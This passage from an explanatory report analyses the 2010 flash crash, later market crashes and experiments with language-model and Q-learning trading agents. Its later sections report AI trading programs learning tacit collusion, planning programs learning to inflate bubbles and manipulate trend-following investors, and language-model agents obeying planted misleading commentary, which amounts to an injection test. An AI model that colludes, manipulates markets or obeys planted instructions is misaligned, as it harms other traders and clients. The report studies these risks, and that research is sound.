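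Depth was also collapsing. At 2:45:28, there were buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's depth. The selling program had sold about 35,000 contracts, or roughly 2,600 a minute, and at that pace it could have used up the remaining bids by itself in under half a minute. Falling prices drove buyers away, and this was probably the most dangerous loop of the afternoon because it raised the loop gain while the shock was still circulating.

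At that moment, an automatic safeguard at the CME paused E-mini trading for five seconds, though traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and then began to rise.

Many individual shares had yet to reach their lowest prices. Many small investors had left *stop-loss orders*, which tell a broker to sell a share automatically if its price falls below a set level. Falling prices triggered these orders, and the resulting sales could push prices down further. Many market makers had withdrawn, and for some shares the only bids left were *stub quotes*, prices as low as one cent that market makers post when they must quote a price but do not want to trade. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place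 at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

By 3:08, the E-mini was almost back to its level before the drop, and most shares had recovered. The day's opening and closing prices show a bad day but no sign of the crash.

### How much did the big sale matter?

The official report treats the selling program as the trigger, in a market that was already fragile. CME Group (2010) disagreed the day after the report came out, pointing out that the program's 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the 5.7 million E-minis traded on 6 May. In the three and a half minutes of steepest decline, the seller accounted for less than 5% of all sales, and it sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising.

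The last figure agrees with the official account, in which the program had sold only 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by the pause. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, a trade-press story about the preliminary findings, describes a firm that sold without buying between 2:32 and 2:51. If this was the same seller, it sold the remaining 40,000 contracts in about six minutes after the pause, more than twice its earlier pace, and the price still rose. The sale alone therefore can't explain the direction of the price, and the number of willing buyers must have mattered a great deal.

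The 5% figure is weaker evidence. A program that sells 9% of the *previous* minute's volume falls behind when volume is rising. If volume doubles each minute, the program's share is 4.5%, even though it is selling twice as fast as a minute earlier. A share of total sales also understates the effect of a seller who does not buy back, since most of the other sales came from traders trading the same contracts among themselves. The CME runs the market, so it has a stake in the answer. Waddell & Reed, which had even more at stake, also denied having disrupted the market.

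Analysts also disagree about how the program sold. The data firm Nanex argued that the program never submitted orders that would trade immediately, and only waited for buyers to accept its offers. The economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who obtained the seller's own trading data, found that half of its orders were limit orders and half were *market orders*, which trade at once at the best available price. If they are right, about half of the program's orders sold directly to the remaining bidders.

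### What the fast traders did

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues produced the most detailed study of who traded, *The Flash Crash* (2017), and their early analysis informed the official report. They had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the accounts on both sides. From more than 15,000 accounts, they picked out those that bought and sold throughout the day without building up large holdings. They classed the 16 most active of these as high-frequency traders and the others, around 190 on an average day, as market makers.

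These traders took positions much too small to absorb the sale. The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. Other traders bought most of the difference, and many of them were probably arbitrageurs selling shares at the same time.

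The study then compared the traders' holdings with the price, second by second. Market makers tended to buy when the price was falling and sell when it was rising, which steadies a market. High-frequency traders tended to do the opposite within the same second. They were good at buying just before a rise and selling just before a fall. On normal days, they made 34% of all purchases that accepted a waiting offer, but 58% of the last such purchases before the price moved up and 15% of the first ones after it had.

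During the crash, the relationship between prices and holdings did not change significantly for the high-frequency traders, but it did for the market makers. Kirilenko and colleagues do not infer causation from these correlations, because prices and holdings influence each other. Still, the result counts against the idea that the high-frequency traders' programs malfunctioned or switched to a new strategy. It suggests that behaviour that did no obvious harm on 5 May was harmful on 6 May because there was much more selling pressure and there were so few buyers.

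The usual summary of this work is that high-frequency traders did not start the crash but made it worse. The claim that they made it worse rests mainly on the 2,000 contracts they sold near the low. That is small next to the 75,000-contract sell order, but almost twice the number that buyers were still bidding for at 2:45:28.

### Broken links between markets

In normal times, arbitrageurs connect a large seller to buyers in other markets. They buy E-minis from the seller and immediately sell SPY or shares to someone else. If they stop, the seller has only the buyers in the E-mini market, and there may be few of them. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) argue in *The flash crash* that this happened on 6 May 2010.

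Their evidence is that prices for the same thing on different exchanges moved apart by unusual amounts seconds before the crash, as *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (Menkveld, 2017) describes. This was true of E-minis and SPY, and also of the 31 shares in the index that fell furthest. The price of 3M shares on one exchange, BATS, had visibly separated from the price on the others just before the steep fall. The shares whose prices separated first were also the first to crash, according to *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen's summary of the research in INSEAD Knowledge.

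After the pause, the E-mini recovered more slowly than SPY, and when the gap was widest, traders could buy E-minis for over 1% less than others were bidding for SPY. The seller was still selling quickly in the cheaper market. In the same study, Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that this cost the seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or about 2.4% to 5.6% of the value of the whole sale. This is a good answer to the CME's point that most of the contracts were sold while prices were rising, because the selling seems to have slowed the E-mini's recovery even though it did not stop it.

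It is less certain that broken arbitrage caused the crash. Arbitrage is risky when prices are moving fast, so arbitrageurs may have stopped because prices had already begun to fall. The order of events supports Menkveld and Yueshen's explanation, but only by a margin of seconds, and they call their evidence "suggestive". A warning signal that fits one crash may also fail to predict the next.

### An early warning that may only measure volume

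Another proposed explanation concerns order flow in the hours before the crash. A market maker loses money when it trades with people who know more than it does, since they sell to it just before the price falls. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011), in *The Microstructure of the "Flash Crash"*, call such order flow *toxic* and argue that market makers leave when the flow becomes too toxic.

Nobody can see directly which traders are well informed, so Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara measured how one-sided trading was. They divided the day into buckets of equal volume, estimated how much of each bucket came from buyers and how much from sellers, and calculated the difference as a share of the bucket's volume. If sellers started 700 of the 1,000 trades in a bucket and buyers started 300, the imbalance is 400/1,000, or 40%. They called the average imbalance over recent buckets VPIN, for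 "volume-synchronized probability of informed trading", and found that it was abnormally high for hours before the crash.

Andersen and Bondarenko (2014), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, dispute this. They found that VPIN peaked after the crash and predicted later price swings poorly. In their analysis, most of its apparent predictive power came from a mechanical link with trading intensity. Trading is usually heavy when traders are nervous, so an indicator that rises with volume will often be high before large price swings, but also on many busy days when none follow.

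Message traffic at the CME set a record on 9 August 2011. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) compare that day with 6 May 2010 and find that E-mini prices followed a very similar path over the same hour of the afternoon, but without a crash. The comparison covers only two days, but it suggests that heavy message traffic in a nervous market was not enough to cause a crash.

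### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, police in London arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, an independent futures trader, on US charges of *spoofing*. A spoofer places orders that he intends to cancel before anyone can accept them, so that other traders see false supply or demand. Prosecutors and the CFTC alleged that Sarao had repeatedly placed large sell orders a few steps away from the current E-mini price, and that this had contributed materially to the crash. If so, this was another case of an output becoming an input, because his orders would have influenced the programs that read the order book.

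CME Group (2015) replied that its own analysis and the regulators' had both found that the futures market did not cause the crash. This is a generous reading of the official report, which places the trigger in that market.

Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 and became the second person convicted of criminal spoofing in US futures markets, according to Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016). He admitted the allegations in the CFTC complaint in a proposed settlement of the civil case. He had faced 22 counts with a combined maximum sentence of 380 years. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home detention because he had helped the government identify other cheats. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020), his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

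Sarao's guilty plea establishes that he broke the law, but not that he caused the crash. Aldrich and colleagues tested whether he caused it, using every change to the E-mini order book, timed to the millisecond. In the hour before the crash, they found a growing surplus of sell orders well away from the current price, consistent with his spoofing. But on the days they examined, a surplus that deep in the book had little or no relationship with later prices, and any effect they could detect was minuscule. They conclude that the crash would very likely have happened without him, and that he could not have foreseen it.

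They don't rule him out entirely. No later test could show that programs didn't look for signals deep in the order book and leave the market because of what they found. In a market close enough to a tipping point, they write, any of the millions of actions taken that day could have started the fall, including his. If that is true, searching for one guilty trader is rather pointless.

Aldrich and colleagues also noticed that some reports of SPY trades reached the public data feed later and later during the crash, which other studies had missed. Traders who relied on the feed therefore saw old prices. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as late, and the recovery started straight after. Firms may simply have fallen behind with their reports because trading was so fast. But perhaps traders withdrew because they could no longer trust the prices, and came back once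 the labels showed which reports were late. In that case, the five-second pause would be only part of the reason the crash ended. Aldrich and colleagues call these observations preliminary.

### Points of agreement

Most of these accounts are compatible. Hardly anyone disputes that buyers were already scarce before 2:32, that a very large seller was active at that time, that traders who normally supply liquidity stopped doing so within minutes, or that no news explains both the fall and the recovery. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, said in his statement *Crash Cart*, "There was no one culprit". Aldrich and colleagues, who are sceptical about Sarao's role, find the official explanation consistent with their data. In their simulation, a large sale when liquidity is thin produces a crash, and another crash becomes more likely as fast traders who use up liquidity increase relative to slower,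 long-term investors.

The argument over how much each factor contributed may never end, because nobody can rerun the afternoon without the large sale or without Sarao. Researchers also do not have the code of the programs that were trading.

For the same reason, nobody can rule out that some of those programs were learning. But none of the explanations for the crash depends on learning. The selling program followed one rule throughout, stop-loss orders are fixed rules by definition, and the high-frequency traders behaved as prices fell much as they had on the days before. Some traders switched off their systems, but they did so in response to that afternoon's prices, so this is also part of the reaction loop.

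### Later crashes

A similar event occurred on 15 October 2014 in the market for US government bonds, one of the largest and most liquid in the world. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., the yield on ten-year bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and came back, with no obvious news to explain it. Yields fall when prices rise, so this was a flash *rally*. Five US agencies investigated, and their Joint Staff Report of July 2015 found no single cause. There was no large order comparable to the sale of 75,000 contracts in 2010. Depth had been shrinking before the rally began, as automated firms and banks reduced the amounts they offered to trade. The episode shows that a loss of liquidity can produce a violent move in either direction, even without one very large trader.

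Two years later, on 7 October 2016, the British pound fell by about 9% against the dollar within minutes and then regained much of the loss. It was shortly after midnight in London and early morning in Asia, when few people trade the pound. A committee of central banks at the Bank for International Settlements again found several causes, including the hour and automatic sales by traders who were hedging options. It also found that a pause in futures trading in Chicago, meant as a safeguard, may have made things worse, because traders elsewhere relied on futures prices and stopped quoting without them. The committee saw the crash as another in a series of such events, which had begun to affect even very liquid markets.

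An earlier crash, in April 2013, began with a shared signal, a false report of explosions at the White House that hackers posted from the Associated Press's Twitter account. US share prices dropped at once and recovered within minutes, when it became clear that the report was false. Programs that trade on headlines were an obvious possible cause, although people can also sell quickly on such news.

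The crypto crash of 10 October 2025 began when President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Over the following day, exchanges automatically closed, or *liquidated*, more than $19 billion of positions that traders had taken with borrowed money. A trader who borrows 19 dollars for every dollar of her own loses her whole stake if the price falls by 5%, so the exchange's program sells her position before the price falls that far. The sale lowers the price and brings the next trader closer to liquidation. Liquidations work much like stop-loss orders, except that the trader can't choose to wait, and more borrowing raises the loop gain.

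Links between markets failed in this crash too. USDe, a token designed to be worth one dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest exchange, while it stayed close to a dollar elsewhere. Traders on Binance had pledged the token as security for their loans, and Binance valued it at the depressed price on its own exchange, which led to further liquidations. The wider fall was only partly a flash crash, because Bitcoin regained only some of its losses in the next few days. Because the fall began with a real shock, it is hard to say how much of it was amplification and how much was a sensible response to bad news.

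### Thousands of tiny crashes

All of these events lasted minutes or longer, so people had at least some time to react. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson and colleagues (2013) searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for much faster events. They counted cases in which a price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 crashes and upward spikes, roughly a dozen per trading day.

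Johnson and colleagues point out that even a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that he is in check. Many of the spikes ended sooner than that, and the statistical pattern of their sizes changed at durations of a little under a second. They conclude that below this limit, machines trade only with other machines. They explain the spikes with a model in which many programs choose from a few strategies, crowd into the same one and all trade in the same direction.

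*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) gives a more mundane explanation for many such events. It examines the four most volatile months of the same period and attributes them to a type of order called an *intermarket sweep order*. US rules normally require an exchange to pass an order on if another exchange has a better price. A trader who uses a sweep order takes over that duty by sending orders to the best quotes on all exchanges at the same time. Each exchange may then fill its part immediately, at worse and worse prices if the order is large. The rules protect only the best quote on each exchange, so the trader may ignore better prices further down in the other order books.

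One large order of this kind can meet the definition of a crash by itself. For a $20 share, a change of 0.8% is 16 cents. If the order book is thin, a single sweep order can push the price down in 16 one-cent steps within a few thousandths of a second. No program has reacted to any other, so there is no feedback loop, even though the rapid series of falling prices in the record looks like a chain reaction.

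Both explanations may apply to the same crash, since a sweep order may also set off reactions from other programs. Price records alone can't separate them without data on who sent each order and when, which Kirilenko and colleagues had for the E-mini. *HFTs and Flash Events Trading Activity and Liquidity Dynamics around MFCs*, a study of whether high-frequency traders trigger these small crashes, deepen them or lead the recovery, notes that research on their role is still limited. The count of 18,520 is good evidence that prices often jump faster than anyone can follow, but it doesn't show how many jumps came from feedback among machines.

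## AI traders in experiments and simulated markets

In a simulated market, unlike a real one, researchers can see every order and rerun events with one thing changed. They have tested two kinds of AI trader. Language models read a description of the market and reply with an order, while Q-learning programs start with no knowledge of the market and learn from their profits.

### Following the crowd

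A trader *herds* by ignoring its own information and copying earlier traders. The economists Cipriani and Guarino tested for this in a laboratory experiment with 32 finance professionals in London, published in 2009. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal odds, and eight people trade it one after another. Each receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time, and can see the price and all earlier trades. In the first version, the price starts at 50, rises to 70 after one purchase and reaches 84 after two. It always equals the asset's expected value given the trades so far, so each trader does best to follow the private signal. In the second version, the price barely moves, so after several purchases the asset can be cheap enough that even someone with a bad signal does best to buy.

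In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) gave four language models the same test. In the first version, the models followed their signals in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. In the second, they followed them in 97%, compared with 51%. The models never herded in either version, and when they ignored their signals, they traded against the crowd.

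This was partly a mistake. In nearly two-thirds of decisions, the models estimated the asset's value from their own signal alone, which gives 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, and ignored the information in other agents' trades. One agent with a bad signal bought at a price of 15.52 because its estimate of 30 was higher. But the price was low because others had sold, and combining that information with the bad signal gives a value of about 7.

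In a further test, Hansen and Lee guided the models towards maximum profit by telling them when herding was optimal. In the second version, the models herded in 47% of decisions, and their expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experimental currency. Asking them to act as professional traders or as rational, payoff-maximising agents had made little difference. A bank couldn't give such precise guidance because it doesn't know in advance when herding will be profitable. But an agent that learned from its profits would have an incentive to learn herding without that guidance.

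Hansen and Lee also swapped the colours of the signals, so that red meant good news and green meant bad. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, even though the instructions explained the colours. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. Thousands of agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet would all have made the same mistake at once.

The test creates a reaction loop because each trade changes the price and history that the next agent sees. The test lasts only eight trades, too few for a bubble to build up and burst.

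### Bubbles

A longer experiment, well known for producing bubbles among human traders, gives each trader some cash and four shares. Each period, a share pays a dividend of either 0.40 or 1.00, with equal probability, and cash earns 5% interest. After 30 periods, the experimenter buys back every share for 14. These terms make a share worth 14 throughout, because the average dividend of 0.70 is 5% of 14. Anyone who pays much more is betting on a higher resale price.

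In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran this market with 20 copies of a single language model, testing six models in turn. They also ran 19 markets with people. The average human price was typically about 21 away from the true value of 14. The gap was less than 1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and about 5 for GPT-3.5, the worst of the six.

But the models did not all behave the same way. Grok-2 and Mistral Large produced small bubbles that burst, GPT-3.5 produced one that didn't burst, and Gemini 1.5 Pro priced the share well below its value before correcting. When Henning and colleagues put four copies of each model into one market, prices stayed near 14 in two runs, but the third produced a clear bubble. Three runs are too few to show how common such bubbles are. The models may also have recognised the experiment from their training data, since it is a classic with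 a simple solution.

Agents in these markets could write notes and read them in later periods, which created a learning loop. The loop was weak because the models' weights stayed fixed and the agents had only 30 periods to learn from.

In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) found more human-like behaviour in another simulated auction. Their language-model agents tended to sell shares that had gained and keep those that had lost, and they expected recent price changes to continue. Together, the agents reproduced several patterns from the classic experiments with people, such as unmet demand predicting higher prices later. Language models therefore do not always produce muted bubbles.

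An AI trader's instructions also affect how it trades. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) gave copies of GPT-4o different roles, such as value investor, market maker or optimist. The agents kept to these roles even when this lost them money. In one market with eight agents and a share worth $28, the price rose towards that value within 15 rounds when it started at $14, but stayed far above it when it started at $56.

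Lopez-Lira concludes that the agents were better at correcting low prices than high ones under these conditions. But two of the eight agents were told to be optimistic and none to be pessimistic, which could explain the difference. In another example in the paper, the price fell from $56 at the open to $28 a round later, so the result probably depends on the mix of agents or on chance. The agents stick to their roles regardless of losses, much as fixed rules would, so the study mainly tests a reaction loop.

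### When forecasts set the next price

Feedback is easiest to see when forecasts determine the price directly. del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, repeated an experiment in which six people forecast a price for 50 rounds, with rewards for accuracy. There are two kinds of market:

amplifying: price = (20/21) × (average forecast + 3) + noise

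damping: price = (20/21) × (123 − average forecast) + noise

The first resembles a share market, where people who expect a higher price buy, which raises the price. The second resembles a crop market, where farmers who expect a higher price plant more, which lowers it. In both, if everyone forecasts 60, the price stays at 60, apart from noise.

If everyone forecasts the last price, the size of the loop gain is 20/21, or about 0.95, in both markets. After one round, an error of 10 becomes 9.5 in the amplifying market and −9.5 in the damping one. The size of the error halves in about 14 rounds in both markets.

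Following trends destabilizes the damping market much more easily than the amplifying one. If every forecaster in the amplifying market predicts the last price plus the whole of its last change, the price moves in waves about 29 rounds long, each roughly half the size of the one before. The waves grow only if forecasters add more than 1.05 times the last change. In the damping market, the swings grow if forecasters add just 3% of the last change. A forecaster there does much better to average the last price with the previous forecast, which removes almost 98% of the error in one round if everyone does it.

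People in the original experiment added about two-thirds of the last change in the amplifying market and none in the damping one. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also followed trends only in the amplifying market, and GPT-3.5 did so more strongly than people. The models may not have learned to do this from experience, because the researchers told them which kind of market they were in.

In the damping market, people settled near 60 within about 10 rounds, GPT-4 in 10 to 15 and GPT-3.5 in about 25. In the amplifying market, GPT-4 soon settled slightly above 60, while GPT-3.5 produced long swings that looked like bubbles. One of these began to reverse when an agent lowered its forecast by 2.5, although the agent still predicted a rise in its written reasoning. Random variation in the model's output seems to have stopped the bubble, so less random agents might have kept it going longer.

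del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also varied how many of its own earlier answers each agent could read. All the agents saw the full history of prices and forecasts, but the earlier answers included their reasoning. With only the latest answer, GPT-4 did not settle in either market. With three or five, it settled in both. This is a learning loop in which the experience is stored as text, and it shows that a small change in memory can decide whether a group settles. The models date from 2023, however, and newer ones may need less help from their notes.

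### Similar traders with good and bad information

In most of these markets, every agent ran on the same model. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) also studied how similarly different models trade, in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and measured how strongly each model's orders responded to the gap between a share's price and its value. They then compared the part of each order that this gap did not explain across the models.

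The unexplained parts were correlated, so averaging over any number of models would still leave about half the variance of a single model. The correlation was higher between models that scored better on general capability tests unrelated to finance, and sharing a developer made no significant difference. The analysis covers 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the evidence is weaker than 21 independent comparisons would be.

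Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in which a share's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. As they replaced more of the random traders with copies of one language model, the price followed the true value more closely. With only AI traders, the average error was 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet had the largest error although it is the most capable of the three. It placed smaller orders for a given gap between the price and the true value.

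The researchers next gave every agent eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and telling the agents to trade on a lower one. After the jump to 120, an agent that believed this would put the value at 92 to 96 and sell at 100 when it should buy. The error grew with the number of AI traders, and in an all-AI market it was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 68% of Gemini's moved the price towards the true value. With ordinary mixed commentary, all their orders did.

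Similarity therefore helped when the shared information was right and did harm when it was wrong. But the simulated markets do not show that more capable models are riskier, because each market contained copies of only one model, so all were similarly uniform. The misinformation test also measures obedience, since the comments included instructions. It tests the reaction loop, because the agents saw recent prices and their own holdings but had no notes on whether earlier commentary had proved right.

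### Wealth management for millions of clients

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated an industry of AI wealth managers to find when they would all sell together. Each client has an agent that forms views on 20 shares, adjusts the portfolio, checks its risk and trades. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, but Kohli based the correlation between their views on measurements of real models, including those by Ross and colleagues. Simulated price movements combine the real returns of 20 large US companies from 1990 to 2022 with the effect of the agents' orders.

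Two automatic rules protect clients from losses. Half the agents have a *volatility target*, which cuts their shareholdings when prices swing more than usual. Three in ten have a *drawdown control*, which halves their holdings after a loss of more than 15%. Clients talk to their agents more after large price movements, which leads to more trading at those times.

Kohli's main measure is how far the agents' own trading lowers the market over five days in the worst 1% of cases. The drop was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5%, and 2.16% at 15%. At each share, it was about one and a half to two times as large as with a traditional automated adviser that had the same views but reviewed each client only once a month.

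Reliance on a few models did not explain these falls. One company had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, and at that concentration, the views of any number of agents vary about as much as those of two independent investors. But moving from independent views to a single provider left worst-case selling about the same or slightly lower. An agent usually pays for a share it likes by selling another, so shared views cause crowding in particular shares. For the whole market to fall, agents must sell everything at the same time, which the automatic rules cause them to do.

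The number of providers did matter when one provider's model received a false signal. A false pessimistic signal to the dominant model, used by 80% of agents, lowered the market by up to 1.05%. With ten equal providers, the same signal to one of them lowered it by 0.19%.

Kohli then tried various remedies on identical sets of clients and price histories, with agents managing 5% of the market:

| Remedy | Change in worst-case selling |
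|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | No measurable change |
| More personalised views | 3% to 6% higher |
| Random noise in each agent's views | Up to 12% higher |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% lower |
| Trades spread over ten days | 36% lower |
| Varied settings for the risk rules | 52% lower |
| A cap on AI trading when its total volume is high | 27% to 59% lower |
| Five-day trades, varied settings and a cap together | 63% lower |

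Adding noise was the worst remedy. It made agents trade far more and cost clients up to 2.26% a year, but left the automatic rules as synchronised as before. The strictest cap worked well by itself, but it restricted trading on 54% of days, too often for an emergency measure. In the combined remedy, a looser cap applied on only 0.7% of days, because the other two changes had already spread out the selling. The combination had no measurable cost to clients and worked about equally well under 14 alternative sets of assumptions.

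The best single remedy depends on the rule. When all agents had volatility targets, varying the settings reduced worst-case selling by 65% and spreading trades over five days reduced it by 19%. When all had drawdown controls, spreading trades reduced it by 34%, while varying the settings had no clear effect. Clients with different portfolios already reach a 15% loss at different times, so varying the settings had less synchronisation to remove.

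Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market, and found that fast crashes were the main danger. In the 2020 replay, the simulated index fell by 39.7% without the agents. They deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points, or by 2.5 points with the combined remedy. In the 2008 replay, the agents sold early and bought back before the market reached the bottom, and the final low was slightly shallower than without them.

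Feedback among the agents was weak. Even in a harsher version, where all agents had automatic rules and prices responded in direct proportion to orders, the estimated loop gain reached only 0.06. By the formula for repeated rounds of selling, that makes a shock about 6% larger. Kohli's warning index, which is based on total AI trading and market prices, forecast worst-case selling equally well with and without the loop gain. Most of the damage came from many agents reacting at once to the same market movement rather than to one another's sales.

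The gain may be low partly because of what the model leaves out. It covers only large US shares, which are easy to sell, and has no other traders who might anticipate the agents' sales and sell first. Such traders could make a fall worse, although others might buy and limit it. The agents' rules also never change, so the model tests only the reaction loop. In reality, a firm whose clients lost money in a crash would probably change its settings, and its rivals might copy the change. The replacement loop could then make the firms' settings similar again.

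### Traders that learn from profit

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which several Q-learning traders, programs that change their own trading rules, have private information about an asset's value. A program can profit by trading heavily on this information, but heavy trading reveals it through the price and leaves less profit for everyone. The programs learned to trade less heavily and earned more than they would have under competition, without any agreement or communication. The market became less liquid, and prices reflected less of the programs' private information.

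The programs learned this in two ways. In the first, when there is little random trading, an unusual price shows that one program has traded too heavily, and the others can penalise it through their own trades. Dou told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal, that such penalties keep all the programs from trading too aggressively. This resembles the price wars in the simulations by Calvano and colleagues, although here the programs have to detect a rival's move from a noisy price.

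When there is a lot of random trading, programs trade lightly because of a flaw in how they learn. Suppose heavy trading earns 10 on average but with large swings, while light trading always earns 8. A program with correct estimates and a learning rate of 0.1 trades heavily and loses 40. Its estimate for heavy trading drops from 10 to 5, so it switches to light trading, and only exploration can correct the mistake. A lucky trade has no such lasting effect, because the program keeps trading heavily and its later results soon correct the overestimate. Bad luck therefore pushes all the programs towards light trading, which happens to raise their joint profits. Goldstein (2026), in a presentation at a European Central Bank forum, called the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and this one "artificial stupidity".

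Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it normally means a secret agreement, and the researchers themselves say there was none. The objection to the word is fair, especially for the second mechanism, in which no program responds to what another has done. But other traders face the same poorer prices whatever the behaviour is called. The lack of an agreement also makes the behaviour harder to police because, as Goldstein notes, regulators detect collusion among people by looking for communication or shared intent.

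A study described in an interview published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) compared how Q-learning investors, which learn from profit, and language models behaved when an investment became fragile. The Q-learning investors tended to act together, but often made the wrong decision, such as all withdrawing their money early, because their past experience had reinforced it. The language models stayed closer to the decisions recommended in economic theory and did not overreact, but their group behaviour was harder to predict.

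In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji also study programs that plan ahead, taking account of how today's trades will affect later prices. These programs trade alongside investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs with limited ability to correct prices.

Suppose the programs buy together and raise a price from 100 to 104, paying about 102 on average. Trend followers then buy, and each rise leads to another half as large, so the price climbs by 2, then 1, and so on up to 108. The programs then sell together at about 106 on average, which lowers the price to 104. This fall makes the trend followers sell too, and the price returns to 100. The programs have made about 4 per share, and the market has gone through a bubble and a crash without any news.

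In the simulations, the programs learned to create such bubbles and then sell in a coordinated way, which Goldstein says leads to a "crash-like reversal". Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes this as manipulation of trend-following investors. The programs use their learning loop to discover how to set off the trend followers' reaction loop. The strategy depends on trend followers buying into every rise. If they learned from their losses, they might stop, and the programs would have to look for a new strategy. People may also be harder to exploit than this suggests, since Goldstein reports early theoretical work in which people still have an advantage over AI traders in many cases.

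### How much the agents learned from one another

In these experiments, the effect of AI traders on a market depended heavily on what they had in common. Copies of a model kept prices accurate when they shared a true signal but distorted them when the signal was false. Agents with different views still sold together if they had the same risk rule. The experiments do not show that AI traders are generally steadier or more dangerous than people. Testing one agent alone would reveal little about these effects, because a risk rule such as a volatility target is sensible for any single client.

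Very few of the studies let agents keep adapting to one another. The language models had fixed weights, traded for between eight and about a hundred rounds, and could learn, if at all, only through a few pages of notes. The Q-learning programs did learn from one another at length, but the collusion paper examines how they behave once learning has stabilised, as Yang (2025) pointed out in slides discussing it. By then, each program's environment has largely stopped changing. The results therefore show what behaviour the programs can settle into, but provide much less evidence about how prices behave while they are learning or what happens when a new competitor disturbs that behaviour. None of the studies tests the replacement loop.

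In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Bank of England and the Deutsche Bundesbank are building a test market to compare portfolio managers based on language models with managers that follow fixed rules. The project will examine what makes their decisions more alike, whether stress amplifies this similarity, and which interventions change it. The BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026, and the project poster lists a proof of concept and a report as planned outputs. The published plans cover how agents respond to information and constraints over time, but do not mention agents that retrain on one another's behaviour.

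## Where the comparison with flash crashes holds and where it fails

Experiments have barely tested agents that keep adapting to one another, so people who worry about such agents often point to the flash crash of 2010 instead. The crash supports some of their claims much better than others.

### Claims that rest on the comparison

Hammond and colleagues count "destabilising dynamics" among seven factors that can make groups of AI agents fail. They mean that systems that adapt to one another can produce dangerous feedback loops and become unpredictable. The five forms they list are feedback loops, cycles, chaos, phase transitions (sudden shifts like the one that moved the two hunters from stag to hare) and distributional shift, in which agents meet conditions unlike those they trained in. They also argue that errors acceptable in isolation could compound in a network of agents, citing Kirilenko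 and colleagues' study of the 2010 trading records among other works.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas made a similar argument in *Regulating for "Normal AI Accidents"* (2018), drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on accidents in places such as nuclear power stations. Perrow held that small faults will sometimes combine into a disaster when the parts of a system interact in complicated ways and a fault in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. Maas expects AI systems to have such accidents because they are often opaque, closely linked and exposed to competition.

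Jonathan Hall sits on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors threats to the financial system as a whole. In *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024) called flash crashes a "concerning precedent". He worried that the behaviour of high-frequency traders might spread to programs with much larger positions. In November 2026 he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

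*Army of None* (2018), by Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, describes a military version of the flash crash, a "flash war" in which opposing automated weapons could escalate a clash faster than their commanders could act. Suppose one side programs its drones to answer fire with equal force and the other side programs its drones to answer with one and a half times as much. After an accidental shot, the firing would grow by half with each exchange, compounding as the two booksellers' prices did, and after ten exchanges it would be about 58 times as heavy.

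### What carries over

At its worst, the 2010 crash moved too fast for people to respond, and an automatic pause in trading steadied the price. Hammond and colleagues expect that agents that act without waiting for human input will have a competitive advantage over those that wait. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, doubts that relying on a human in the loop for every action is realistic. But speed prevents people from intervening only when the feedback loop is fast, and some loops are slower, such as the one that raised the price of the book about flies over several weeks.

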